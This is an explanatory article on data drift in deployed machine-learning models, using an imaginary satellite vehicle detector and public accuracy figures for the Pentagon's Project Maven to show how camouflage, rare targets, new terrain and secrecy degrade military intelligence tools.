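# Data drift in deployed machine-learning systems and the risk it poses to intelligence tools

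## What data drift is and how it arises

Data drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model receives after deployment. To build such a model, developers collect example inputs, label each with the true answer (established independently of the model), and adjust the model until its answers mostly match the labels. They then test it on labelled examples they held back and record the score. A year later the model may be processing images from another season, camera or country, where its accuracy could be quite different from the recorded score.

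Armed forces and intelligence services encounter data drift in operational intelligence tools, the software that analysts or commanders use daily to find, sort or interpret information. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a review for the Swiss defence procurement office armasuisse, describes what models can do in each branch of intelligence work. Analysts can use them to detect and locate objects in imagery and to identify faked pictures. They can also use them to translate open sources such as news and social media, look for disinformation, and try to anticipate riots or wars. In signals and cyber work, models can help analysts examine the radio spectrum, classify attacks and work out who was behind them. The review describes opportunities rather than systems in service, so it shows which kinds of task drift could affect but not how far any agency relies on models for them.

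### The assumption behind a test score

The distribution of a body of data is how often each kind of input or outcome occurs in it. A test score estimates how often a model will be right, but only on new inputs from the same distribution as the test data. Statisticians express this condition by assuming that examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no example influences another and all come from one distribution. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls this the fundamental assumption of most machine learning. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes the classical set-up as one in which the distribution stays the same through training, testing and use.

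A common way of making a test set assumes that the data a model processes in use will resemble its training data. Developers shuffle one collection of images and set aside a random part for testing. This ensures that the test images resemble the training images, but not that images collected the next winter will. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model learned from and that of the data it processes in use.

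An imaginary tool that looks for military vehicles in satellite images illustrates the consequences. The tool cuts each image into small square tiles, and its detector flags those it classes as containing a vehicle. Its developers trained the detector on desert images in which one tile in five contained vehicles. It flags 90% of the tiles that contain vehicles (its recall) and 5% of those that do not (its false-alarm rate).

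### Three kinds of shift

Write X for an input, here a tile, and Y for the right answer, here "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The joint distribution P(X,Y) is how often each tile turns up together with each answer. It splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each sort of tile is, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a tile of a given appearance contains a vehicle. P(Y) is the share of tiles with and without vehicles, and P(X|Y) is how common each appearance is within each of those groups. P(X)P(Y|X) equals P(Y)P(X|Y) because both give the probability of each combination of appearance and contents, whichever one the calculation starts from. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

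In covariate shift ("covariates" is the statisticians' word for inputs), P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. When the detector moves from desert to snow, the images change, but a tank should still be labelled a tank. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a software library that tests data for such changes, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. *CaDrift* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on sunny days and so had no training examples of cars in snow. Accuracy can fall even though the right answers haven't changed, because the model only approximates P(Y|X). The approximation is close where training examples were plentiful and rough where they were few, and covariate shift can move the inputs into the region where it is rough.

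In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, if a brigade leaves the area, fewer tiles contain vehicles, but those that do look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital model that was trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia and suddenly reports it in 5% of patients in January. The paper argues that label shift is the natural assumption when Y causes X, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images. Covariate shift fits problems where X causes Y, such as forecasting unrest from economic conditions.

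Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the right answer for the same input has changed. Suppose an armed group uses a phrase in its messages to mean a delivery of food, then starts using it for ammunition. A model that sorts intercepted messages receives the same words as before but now sorts them wrongly. Two examples in DataEval's documentation, both for a vehicle detector, are a new variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in a different one, and a change in the standards for labelling images. The inputs may look no different, so finding this kind of change typically takes labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes.

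These definitions separate changes that can occur together. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) points out that a change in one factor forces a change in at least one other. Label shift, for example, also changes P(Y|X), as González and colleagues show. When vehicles become rarer, a blurred shape that was probably a truck is now probably a rock, although the definition of a truck has not changed. It seems best to reserve "concept drift" for cases where the meaning of the input changes, and to treat other changes in P(Y|X) as a consequence of the new base rate.

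González and colleagues also describe a mixed case from marine biology, where software counts plankton by broad group and a rise in one group often comes from a single species within it. The military equivalent would be an increase in vehicle tiles that came entirely from tanks under camouflage nets. Vehicle tiles would then be more common, but the typical one would also look different, so there would no longer be reason to expect a recall of 90%.

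The vocabulary is a mess, and a reader who moves between papers has to check each author's definitions.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What holds | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The right answer for each input | Virtual drift, population shift, sampling shift |
| Label shift | The share of each true class | The look of each class | Prior probability shift, target shift, global drift |
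| Concept drift | The right answer for the same input | Possibly the mix of inputs | Real drift, concept shift, population drift |

"Population shift" and "population drift" mean different things. "Concept shift" can mean a change in the relation between input and answer, but Hinder and colleagues note that some authors use it for any abrupt change. Many researchers who study data streams call any change in P(X,Y) "concept drift". Hinder and colleagues also record the use of "data drift" for a change in P(X) alone, while Voutaz uses "concept/data drift" as the name of a single problem.

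From here on, data drift means a change over time in P(X), the distribution of a deployed model's inputs. Covariate shift that develops during use is data drift by definition. Label shift nearly always causes data drift, since fewer vehicles means fewer tiles that look like vehicles. Concept drift can happen without data drift. If a tool is first deployed in a region unlike its training data, there is a distribution shift from the first day, but it isn't data drift because the inputs haven't changed over time.

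### When vehicles become rare

If the share of tiles with vehicles falls from 20% to 2%, but the vehicles and empty desert look the same as before, the change is pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed model's recall and false-alarm rate then stay the same. The detector's output depends only on the tile, so if vehicle tiles look the same, it flags the same share of them. The counts for 10,000 tiles are as follows.

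| | Vehicles in 20% of tiles | Vehicles in 2% of tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tiles flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Vehicle tiles missed | 200 | 20 |
| Empty tiles flagged | 400 | 490 |
| Empty tiles left unflagged | 7,600 | 9,310 |
| Accuracy (all correct answers) | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Precision (correct flags) | 82% | 27% |

Accuracy has gone up because the detector is right on 95% of empty tiles but only 90% of vehicle tiles, and more of the tiles are now empty. Precision, the share of a model's detections that are right, has fallen sharply because the few real vehicles are now outnumbered by false alarms from a slightly larger area of empty ground. An analyst who used to find a vehicle behind four flags in five now finds one behind roughly one in four. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 98%.

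With π for the share of tiles that contain vehicles, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tests the formula relating precision to prevalence on real records, though financial ones. Its detector scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and treats each as a sign of an economic announcement, which can be checked against official calendars. On the days of US Federal Reserve meetings, when every time window held an announcement, precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, when 82% of windows held one, precision was 91%. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, when only 10.5% did, precision fell to 18%. The formula gives 17.7% for those days, whereas averaging the first two results would give 95.5%.

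This detector had a very high false-alarm rate, about 36%. Testing on the Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed this, because that set had no empty windows in which a false alarm could occur. A similar problem arises with a vehicle detector that has been tested successfully on images of known bases.

The formula matches the measurement closely partly because its prediction of 17.7% used the recall measured on the third set. By Huang and colleagues' counts, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates but only about two-thirds on the others, so the announcements differed in kind as well as in frequency. With the recall from the Federal Reserve dates, the formula would have predicted 23%, which is still far closer to the measured value than 95.5%. However, a real move to new data seldom involves label shift alone, and the test covers only one financial instrument and one family of detector.

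Label shift also makes a model's stated confidence less reliable. Many detectors attach a probability to each answer, and a detector is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. Of the tiles it scores at 50%, for example, half should contain vehicles. González and colleagues observe that a model cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples with different shares of each class. Suppose the imaginary detector was well calibrated when 20% of tiles contained vehicles. A score of 50% then raises the odds of a vehicle from 1:4 to 1:1, which means that vehicle tiles are four times as likely as empty ones to receive that score. If only 2% of tiles contain vehicles, the same score raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%, but the detector still reports 50%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports similar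 problems across 30 medical image tasks, where a change in how common a disease was could make the model poorly calibrated, the threshold for raising a flag unsuitable and the published performance scores less relevant.

### From desert to snow

Now keep the share of vehicle tiles at 20% and change the ground. Over desert the detector's accuracy is 94%, as before. Over snow, which its training images did not include, suppose that it is 60%. If the tool's work moves from all desert to 30% desert and 70% snow, overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by how much of each terrain there is:

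0.30 × 94% + 0.70 × 60% = 70%

The detector has not changed. It is as accurate over desert as it was before, and it would have scored 60% over snow from the start, but testing it on desert images could not reveal that.

The size of the change in the inputs does not determine how much accuracy is lost. If the detector had scored 93% over snow, the same move would have lowered its accuracy by less than one point, to 93.3%. The images would have changed just as much, so any method that compares only the images would have reported the same drift. Bayram and colleagues note that changes in the data do not always affect performance, so monitoring the data alone can raise false alarms. It can also miss serious problems, because a small change in the inputs does great damage if it falls where the model is weakest.

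### How fast the change comes

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* defines the width of a drift as the distance between its start and its end. Sudden drift has a width of zero. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure, unforeseen weather and the arrival of COVID-19 as examples of sudden drift. For the vehicle detector, an example might be an overnight change in the software that sharpens the images.

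Many authors distinguish two forms of slower change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) explains them by the process that produces the data. In gradual drift, an old process and a new one run side by side, as when an army replaces one model of truck with another over two years and both appear in the images. In incremental drift, a single process changes slightly at each step, as when a lens slowly clouds over. During the truck replacement, the detector may keep finding every old truck but miss every new one, whereas the clouding lens degrades all images together.

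In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, and the seasons are the usual example. Voutaz mentions object detectors for thermal surveillance cameras, which suffer greatly from seasonal changes in temperature and humidity. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), however, reserves the word "drift" for unforeseeable change and treats hot summers and cool winters as part of what the model should have learned. That is a fair demand on developers, but if they trained the model only on images from one summer, the first snowfall is still a distribution shift, even though it was predictable.

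Hinder and colleagues note that when the same source is sampled over the same period at two different rates, one sample may show drift when the other does not. A satellite that crosses a region at the same local hour each day returns images with no day-night cycle, while a drone that circles for 24 hours records the whole cycle. Bayram and colleagues cite a proposal that a new distribution counts as drift only if it lasts for at least two points in time, which excludes isolated anomalous readings.

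### Where the change comes from

Data drift sometimes arises because the world changes, as when vehicles arrive or leave, crews repaint them, or snow falls. Some of these changes involve what the tool is meant to monitor, and in those cases the drift is itself intelligence. A sudden rise in the share of flagged image tiles, for example, may mean that the detector is faulty or that an army is moving.

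Sometimes the world stays the same but the sensor or the data processing changes. González and colleagues give the example of a partly damaged camera, where the measurements change but the share of each class does not. Faults later in the processing can be harder to recognise. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. When recorded activity drops, the numbers can look the same whether people are listening less or the software has failed to match some users to their records and filled the gaps with zeros. In the first case more subscribers really are about to leave, but in the second nothing about the users has changed.

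Such a fault can also look like concept drift. In the streaming case, a zero used to mean that a listener had lost interest, but after the fault many zeros belong to active listeners. Something similar could happen to the vehicle detector if a processing error turned parts of each image uniformly dark. Dark tiles in the training images were water and held no vehicles. After the error, some dark tiles would cover a vehicle park, so the right answer for an identical tile would have changed although nothing on the ground had. Leest and colleagues stress that the cause matters because it determines the remedy, which may be retraining the model if behaviour has changed or repairing the pipeline if it is broken.

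The remaining source of shift is a change in how people use the tool. A commander may turn it toward a new region or type of target, or run it over every image of a country instead of images of known bases. Huang and colleagues' three sets of dates show how much this can matter even when neither the detector nor the world changes. This is also the only source of shift that an organisation can foresee, because somebody in it has to decide to use the tool differently.

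### Stale records

A stale record is a stored fact that was once true and no longer is. For example, a database may still list a building as a barracks three years after the soldiers moved out and a clinic moved in. Database managers sometimes call this data drift too, but it is a different failure with a different remedy. The vehicle detector may be working perfectly on images of that building that are just like its training images, so comparing new images with old ones would not reveal the error. The database entry stays wrong until somebody checks it against what is there now, and if it describes a target, failing to check can lead to deaths.

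Drift in language models is harder to classify. Voutaz observes that models trained on past facts give outdated suggestions about current events, and classifies this as concept drift. That fits the definitions above, because the question "Who commands the northern district?" is the same input as last year but now has a different correct answer. However, the error comes from an old fact that the model learned in training, which is not stored as an entry that someone could look up and correct.

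## Why intelligence tools are especially exposed

Data drift affects hospitals and banks as well as intelligence agencies. A tool's risk depends on its circumstances, most of which an organisation can judge before deployment by asking the questions in the table. The table also gives typical answers for the imaginary wartime vehicle detector and for two civilian systems, one that looks for fraudulent card payments and one that looks for disease in chest X-rays.

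| Question | Vehicle detector in a war | Card-fraud detector | Chest X-ray model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anybody gain by looking different? | Yes, the opposing army | Yes, the criminals | No |
| Are the targets rare? | Often, and examples are hard to collect | Yes, but a bank handles enough payments to collect many | Some diseases are, but hospitals can pool their cases |
| When does the truth arrive? | Late, in secret or never | Usually within weeks, when customers dispute payments | After further tests, or when the patient returns |
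| Can a crisis send the tool to new terrain or sensors? | Yes, within days | Rarely, though spending habits can change suddenly | Rarely, since hospitals plan for new scanners |
| Can new data reach the developers? | Only if secrecy rules allow it | Yes, often within the bank | Yes, subject to privacy rules |

Intelligence tools are especially exposed to drift because several risk factors tend to occur together and make one another worse. Fraud detectors also face opponents who adapt, but when criminals invent a new kind of card fraud, customers dispute the payments and the bank can retrain its detector on them. When an army starts hiding its trucks, the developers have no comparable record of missed trucks to retrain on.

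### Opponents who change how they look

An opponent can search for a detector's weakest spot by trying several ways of hiding and keeping the ones that work, whereas a change in the weather, such as snow, would expose that spot only by chance. The search doesn't require access to the model. If air strikes keep hitting trucks in the open and missing trucks under nets, the crews will soon put every truck under a net.

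Camouflage is mainly a form of covariate shift, since it changes how a truck looks but not its correct label. The detector's recall falls because its training images included few camouflaged trucks. Decoys lower precision instead. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 tiles contain vehicles, as in the earlier example, and the opponent sets up inflatable tanks in 500 of the 8,000 empty ones. If the decoys are convincing, the detector flags 90% of them, or 450, along with 5% of the remaining 7,500 empty tiles, or 375. Precision drops from 82% to 69%.

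A perfect decoy produces the same image as a tank, but the correct label for that image is now "no vehicle", so this is concept drift. Comparing the new images with the old ones would show only that images that appear to contain tanks had become more common, which would also happen if reinforcements had arrived.

New tactics can produce either kind of shift. If crews who used to park their trucks in rows scatter them among farm buildings, the same trucks appear in different surroundings. If the army starts moving ammunition in civilian vans, the correct label for a picture of a van may change. David Ware, a McKinsey consultant, makes the general point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that a targeting model trained on historic information will be biased towards it.

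An opponent may also interfere with the data directly. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. The opponent could corrupt the data a tool receives in use, for example with false location signals, or the data its developers use to train it. Corrupted training data are a particular problem for a tool that drifts, because developers usually retrain it on recent data, which the opponent has had a chance to influence. If labellers mistake decoys for tanks and the developers retrain on their labels, the new detector will flag decoys as tanks more reliably than the old one did.

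There is little public evidence on how much concealment reduces a detector's performance. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones for the war with Russia, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He gave no count and described no test, and other manufacturers may have had different results. But he sells these drones and wants them to become more autonomous, so he has no obvious motive to play down what they can do. He also said that automatic targeting works well against massive offensives, in which forces do not hide.

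Software can sometimes detect people despite concealment. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes a live raid in the early days of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. During the raid, one of Maven's algorithms found a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

### Rare targets

As vehicles become rarer, a detector raises more false alarms for each correct flag. Rarity also makes the detector harder to train. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. Developers can collect that many pictures of ordinary trucks, but they may struggle to find 1,000 of a missile launcher that an army owns in small numbers and keeps in sheds.

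The available images may also be too much alike. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* contrasts this problem with the position of self-driving car companies, which can film pedestrians and streetlights from many angles and in many conditions. Nobody can do the same with Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Armed forces often have a lot of one kind of data, such as overhead imagery, and very little of any other kind because it was of no use on the battlefield. A missile-launcher detector may therefore have thousands of training images from above and almost none from the side.

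Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic training data, artificial images generated from real ones. These images can show a known launcher in snow or from a new angle, but they cannot show a modification that nobody has photographed.

Collecting data patiently helps when the targets are in the open. Manson told The Wire China that the United States began a major effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and that its developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. She said accuracy is still well short of what anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the algorithms use video from boats with a single camera, and one drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

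Rarity also makes a loss of recall hard to notice. Suppose an agency tests its detector on ten launchers whose positions it has confirmed by other means. With a recall of 90%, the detector should find nine on average. If recall has fallen to 70% and detections are independent, it will still find eight or more about 38% of the time. A good result on ten launchers is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. A hospital can build a larger sample of a rare disease by pooling cases over years and across a country, because the disease looks much the same throughout. Pooling is less reliable for launchers, because the opponent may have repainted those photographed three years ago.

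The number of false alarms grows with the area searched. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, searching a region 100 kilometres by 100 would produce 100,000 false alarms. The review does not give the number of correct detections per square kilometre, so precision cannot be calculated, but few areas of that size contain a comparable number of military vehicles.

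### When the truth is late, secret or unknown

An online shop learns within seconds whether a customer clicked on its recommendation. A doctor who doubts a model's reading of an X-ray can order another scan or a biopsy, and a patient whose tumour the model missed will probably come back with symptoms. Analysts get no such feedback when the vehicle detector misses a truck. They look at the tiles it flags, which gives them some idea of its precision, but they have little reason to look at the rest.

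Agencies use detectors because nobody can examine all the imagery, which also makes it hard to establish what the detectors have missed. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

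Suppose that 200 of 10,000 tiles contain vehicles. The detector flags 670 tiles, and analysts who check every flag find 180 real vehicle tiles. The next month it flags about 580, of which 90 are real. There are two explanations:

| | Half the vehicles left | Nets halved the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with vehicles | 100 | 200 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Real vehicle tiles flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Empty tiles flagged | 495 | 490 |
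| Precision | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Vehicle tiles missed | 10 | 110 |

The analysts see nearly the same thing whether the army has withdrawn or hidden under nets, even though they have checked every flag. To tell which has happened, they would have to examine a sample of unflagged tiles or use a source other than the images. If the nets are good enough to fool a person as well as the model, only the other source will work.

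Some of an intelligence tool's outputs can never be checked. Voutaz notes that most communications are now encrypted, which often leaves analysts with only the metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. A model can flag an unusual pattern of calls, but nobody can mark the flag right or wrong without learning what the callers said. Other outputs take a long time to check, such as a forecast of unrest within six months. An informant's report that would settle whether a shed contained a launcher may be too secret to share with the people who maintain the detector.

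When nobody can visit the site, the "true answer" is usually a person's reading of the same image. According to Manson, Maven's managers first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label images, but their work was inconsistent, and some scrawled expletives on the imagery in frustration. Commercial firms then did the work with varying success, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Even with more money spent on labelling, people and models can fail on the same images. If the labeller and the detector both miss a truck hidden under a net, the detector's answer will be recorded as correct.

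### New terrain and new sensors

Armed forces often cannot choose when they will have to use their tools in new conditions, and they need those tools most in the first days of a crisis. A hospital, by contrast, can compare a new scanner's images with those from the old one before any patient depends on the result, and a self-driving car company can choose when to enter a new city. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. The corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but its cycle for developing, testing and releasing new software with the system's contractors took 90 days.

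The best-known public example of a sensor change is a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021, as reported by Defense One. The Air Force gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time", but that its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

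The evidence is a general's remark, not a study. Defense One reports only that the program performed well under the original conditions, so the size of the fall is unknown. The number of images is also unknown, and "accurate" could refer to recall, precision or the share of all answers that were right. The number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the angle may not explain the whole fall. Military Times, retelling the story in 2026, wrote that the program scored 25% in "real conditions", although Defense One had described a test. Still, a general has little reason to invent a failure in his own service's software, so the remark is decent evidence that accuracy collapsed.

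Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted in Defense One, calls an algorithm "brittle" when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She attributes brittleness to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others, which leaves the algorithm exposed to covariate shift.

Disappointing results on a new platform can also have causes other than data drift. Maven's algorithms had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks, and developers adapted them to run on drones and look for Chinese ships. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says this effort partly failed. She attributes much of the trouble to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting AI to many kinds of drone.

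### The public figures for Maven

Maven has a longer public record than any other military system discussed here, including several accuracy figures. The best known come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven could correctly identify objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarises Bloomberg's report, adds that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. Most of the other figures come from Manson's book and interviews.

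| Conditions | Reported result | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Overall, published in 2024 | About 60% | Military Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Military Times |

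The explanations are consistent with the figures. In the Philippines, Manson says, the objects were different and the background was green instead of desert yellow. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for assessing strike damage.

However, the rows are not directly comparable. Kraus's figure concerns precision because it counts wrong detections. The 60% looks more like recall, the share of objects that Maven identified, but neither summary defines it. The imaginary detector had 95% accuracy and 27% precision on the same images, so a difference between two rows could come from the choice of measure. Maven is also more than one model. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021 and 2022 its managers cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for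 use in Ukraine.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because neither summary of Bloomberg's report includes the analysts' score in bad weather. Fog makes tanks harder for anyone to find, so without that score it is unclear whether the fall below 30% was a weakness specific to the software. Manson says that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also objected that the comparison was unfair, since an algorithm can search far more ground than a person and then pass what it finds to a person for checking.

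Speed can also matter. *Point, click, destroy* describes a planned drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is only one video, chosen because the analyst had been slow.

For a study of drift, the main limitation of the Maven figures is that they compare different conditions and do not track one tool over time. Researchers have measured gradual decay in other fields, but nobody could estimate from these figures how much accuracy a model loses in its first six months of use. They support the narrower claim that a detector trained in one environment can lose more than half of its accuracy in another.

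Probasco comes closer to describing drift in use. Soldiers told her team that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed. It still worked, and the soldiers and developers quickly improved it across different kinds of weather. Some operators switched algorithms off when they noticed a loss of accuracy. She gives no numbers for any of this from her interviews, which ran from June 2023 to February 2024. She also reports that a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, was responsible for testing the system continuously, so the Pentagon may have unpublished records of its performance over time.

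Official claims about Maven since 2024 have mostly been about speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of the NGA, said that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in a recent exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed" human performance among the ways Maven has already helped commanders, but gives no accuracy figure. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, also without an accuracy figure. The models in use in 2026 could be far better than those behind the 60% figure, but outsiders cannot check.

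Outsiders are unlikely to get one soon. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Nearly all the figures above therefore reached the public through Bloomberg or Manson, who works there. Her book rests on hundreds of interviews, but Kraus acknowledges that the people running military projects may sometimes have given her a curated view.

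### Getting data out and models in

When a detector fails on new terrain, its developers need images of that terrain to fix it. They can use such images only if the armed forces have kept them and given permission. Somebody with the right clearance then has to label the images before the developers can retrain the model, test it and install it on the network where analysts work. An online retailer can do most of this on its own servers. A hospital has to respect patients' privacy, but it can often send scans to a developer after removing the names. A military image may itself be secret because it can reveal what a satellite is able to see.

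Maven failed at several of these steps. Its team had access to years of drone video in old cupboards but could not integrate it with current systems. When the team tried to build an algorithm for finding submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the Navy resisted before such data became available. Ware, the McKinsey consultant, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that classification and proprietary data formats make it hard to bring data and development tools together in the Department of Defense.

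Classified networks also make it hard to bring in new models. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System runs on such networks, which severely limits the choice of language models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that it had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily add other models, because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work.

Secrecy slows retraining but does not always prevent it. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors used an existing secure but unclassified network, where companies could share data and software in separate enclaves. Probasco credits the network with bringing in new companies faster. The companies' engineers also worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad, where they could hear directly about a failing algorithm.

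Accounts of the recovery in Ukraine suggest how much time such arrangements can save. Manson told Bateman that the Americans gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain algorithms overnight. She told The Wire China that detection scores, which had dropped to between 10% and 30%, "started to come back up", but that it took time. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, and Kraus writes that by May, after resolving some early technical difficulties, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. These accounts are compatible if one round of retraining took a night and a useful tool took many rounds. The United States could bear a delay of two or three months while supporting another country's defence, but it might not be able to in a war it was fighting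 itself. Manson singles out the opening days as the time when having the right algorithms is critical.

### Less exposed tools

Many intelligence tools fare better on the questions in the table. For a model that counts aircraft on known airfields, the runways stay in place and agencies can collect images of each one in every season, so a well-trained model could stay accurate for a long time. Military Times suggests that Matviyuk's favourable case, targets without camouflage, may apply to Iran, whose permanent bases are much easier to see than most front-line positions in Ukraine. Records of fixed sites can still become outdated, and investigators suspect that an outdated record played a part in the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

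Agencies also control some of their sensors. A satellite's operator knows when engineers will change its software and can photograph the same places before and after. It can also collect images of a region years before it expects to need them, as the United States is doing with Chinese ships. But this control has limits. CSIS, citing Manson, reports that the version of the Maven Smart System used by US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and draws on more now, and a change in any of them can alter what a model receives. Opponents can also disable sensors. Kraus notes that drones are more likely than satellites to be shot down or jammed, so a model trained on drone video could lose its usual input when a war starts.

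Newer models also give reason for optimism because they learn from much broader data. CSIS contrasts computer-vision models, which developers often train for one task on specialised data, with large language models, which learn from web text, books, code and other sources. A vision model with comparable breadth would probably have lost less accuracy in the Philippines, because its training images would have included jungle. In Maven, though, other models find the objects in images. Manson says the language models speed up the decisions that follow.

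Broad training data also has gaps, since the web holds few overhead infrared pictures of missile launchers. Voutaz points out that even the largest models learn from only a subset of the data that might exist and do not take time into account. More data would help a model handle snow and jungle, and might help with common kinds of camouflage net. It would not help with a perfect decoy, because no number of training images can teach a model to tell two identical pictures apart.

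## Estimating the loss of accuracy before a tool is used

Before anyone relies on a model, developers who have several years of labelled data can estimate how quickly it will lose accuracy. They train it on the older data and test it on the newer data, as if they had deployed it some years ago. The result reflects only the kinds of change that occurred in those years, but it is usually closer to what users will experience than a score from a test that mixes old and new data at random.

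### Why a random split hides drift

Suppose the developers of the vehicle detector have images from 2021 to 2024, and the opposing army introduced a new truck in 2023. If the developers shuffle the images and set aside a tenth for testing, pictures of the new truck will end up in both the training set and the test set. The test will then measure how well the detector recognises a truck it was trained on, whereas a detector deployed at the end of 2022 would have been trained without any pictures of that truck. Shuffling can also put two images of the same truck park, taken a week apart, into different sets, so that the detector scores well on one because it memorised the other.

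Research on malware gives an idea of how much this matters when opponents adapt. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious, within the 6% to 19% that various sources gave for Android as a whole. One test was ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers shuffle the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until they have tested on every part. In the realistic test, the detectors learned from the 2014 apps and classified those from 2015 and 2016. The scores are F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is 1 for a perfect detector.

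| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on earlier apps, test on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malicious apps come in families of closely related programs. Shuffling puts at least one member of nearly every family in the training set, but a detector in use soon encounters families that did not exist when it was trained. The third row shows a subtler mistake. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a detector can tell them apart by age, for example by whether they use functions that Android introduced later. Similarly, a vehicle detector might learn to detect snow instead of vehicles if its training pictures of vehicles came from a winter campaign and those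 of empty ground from a summer survey.

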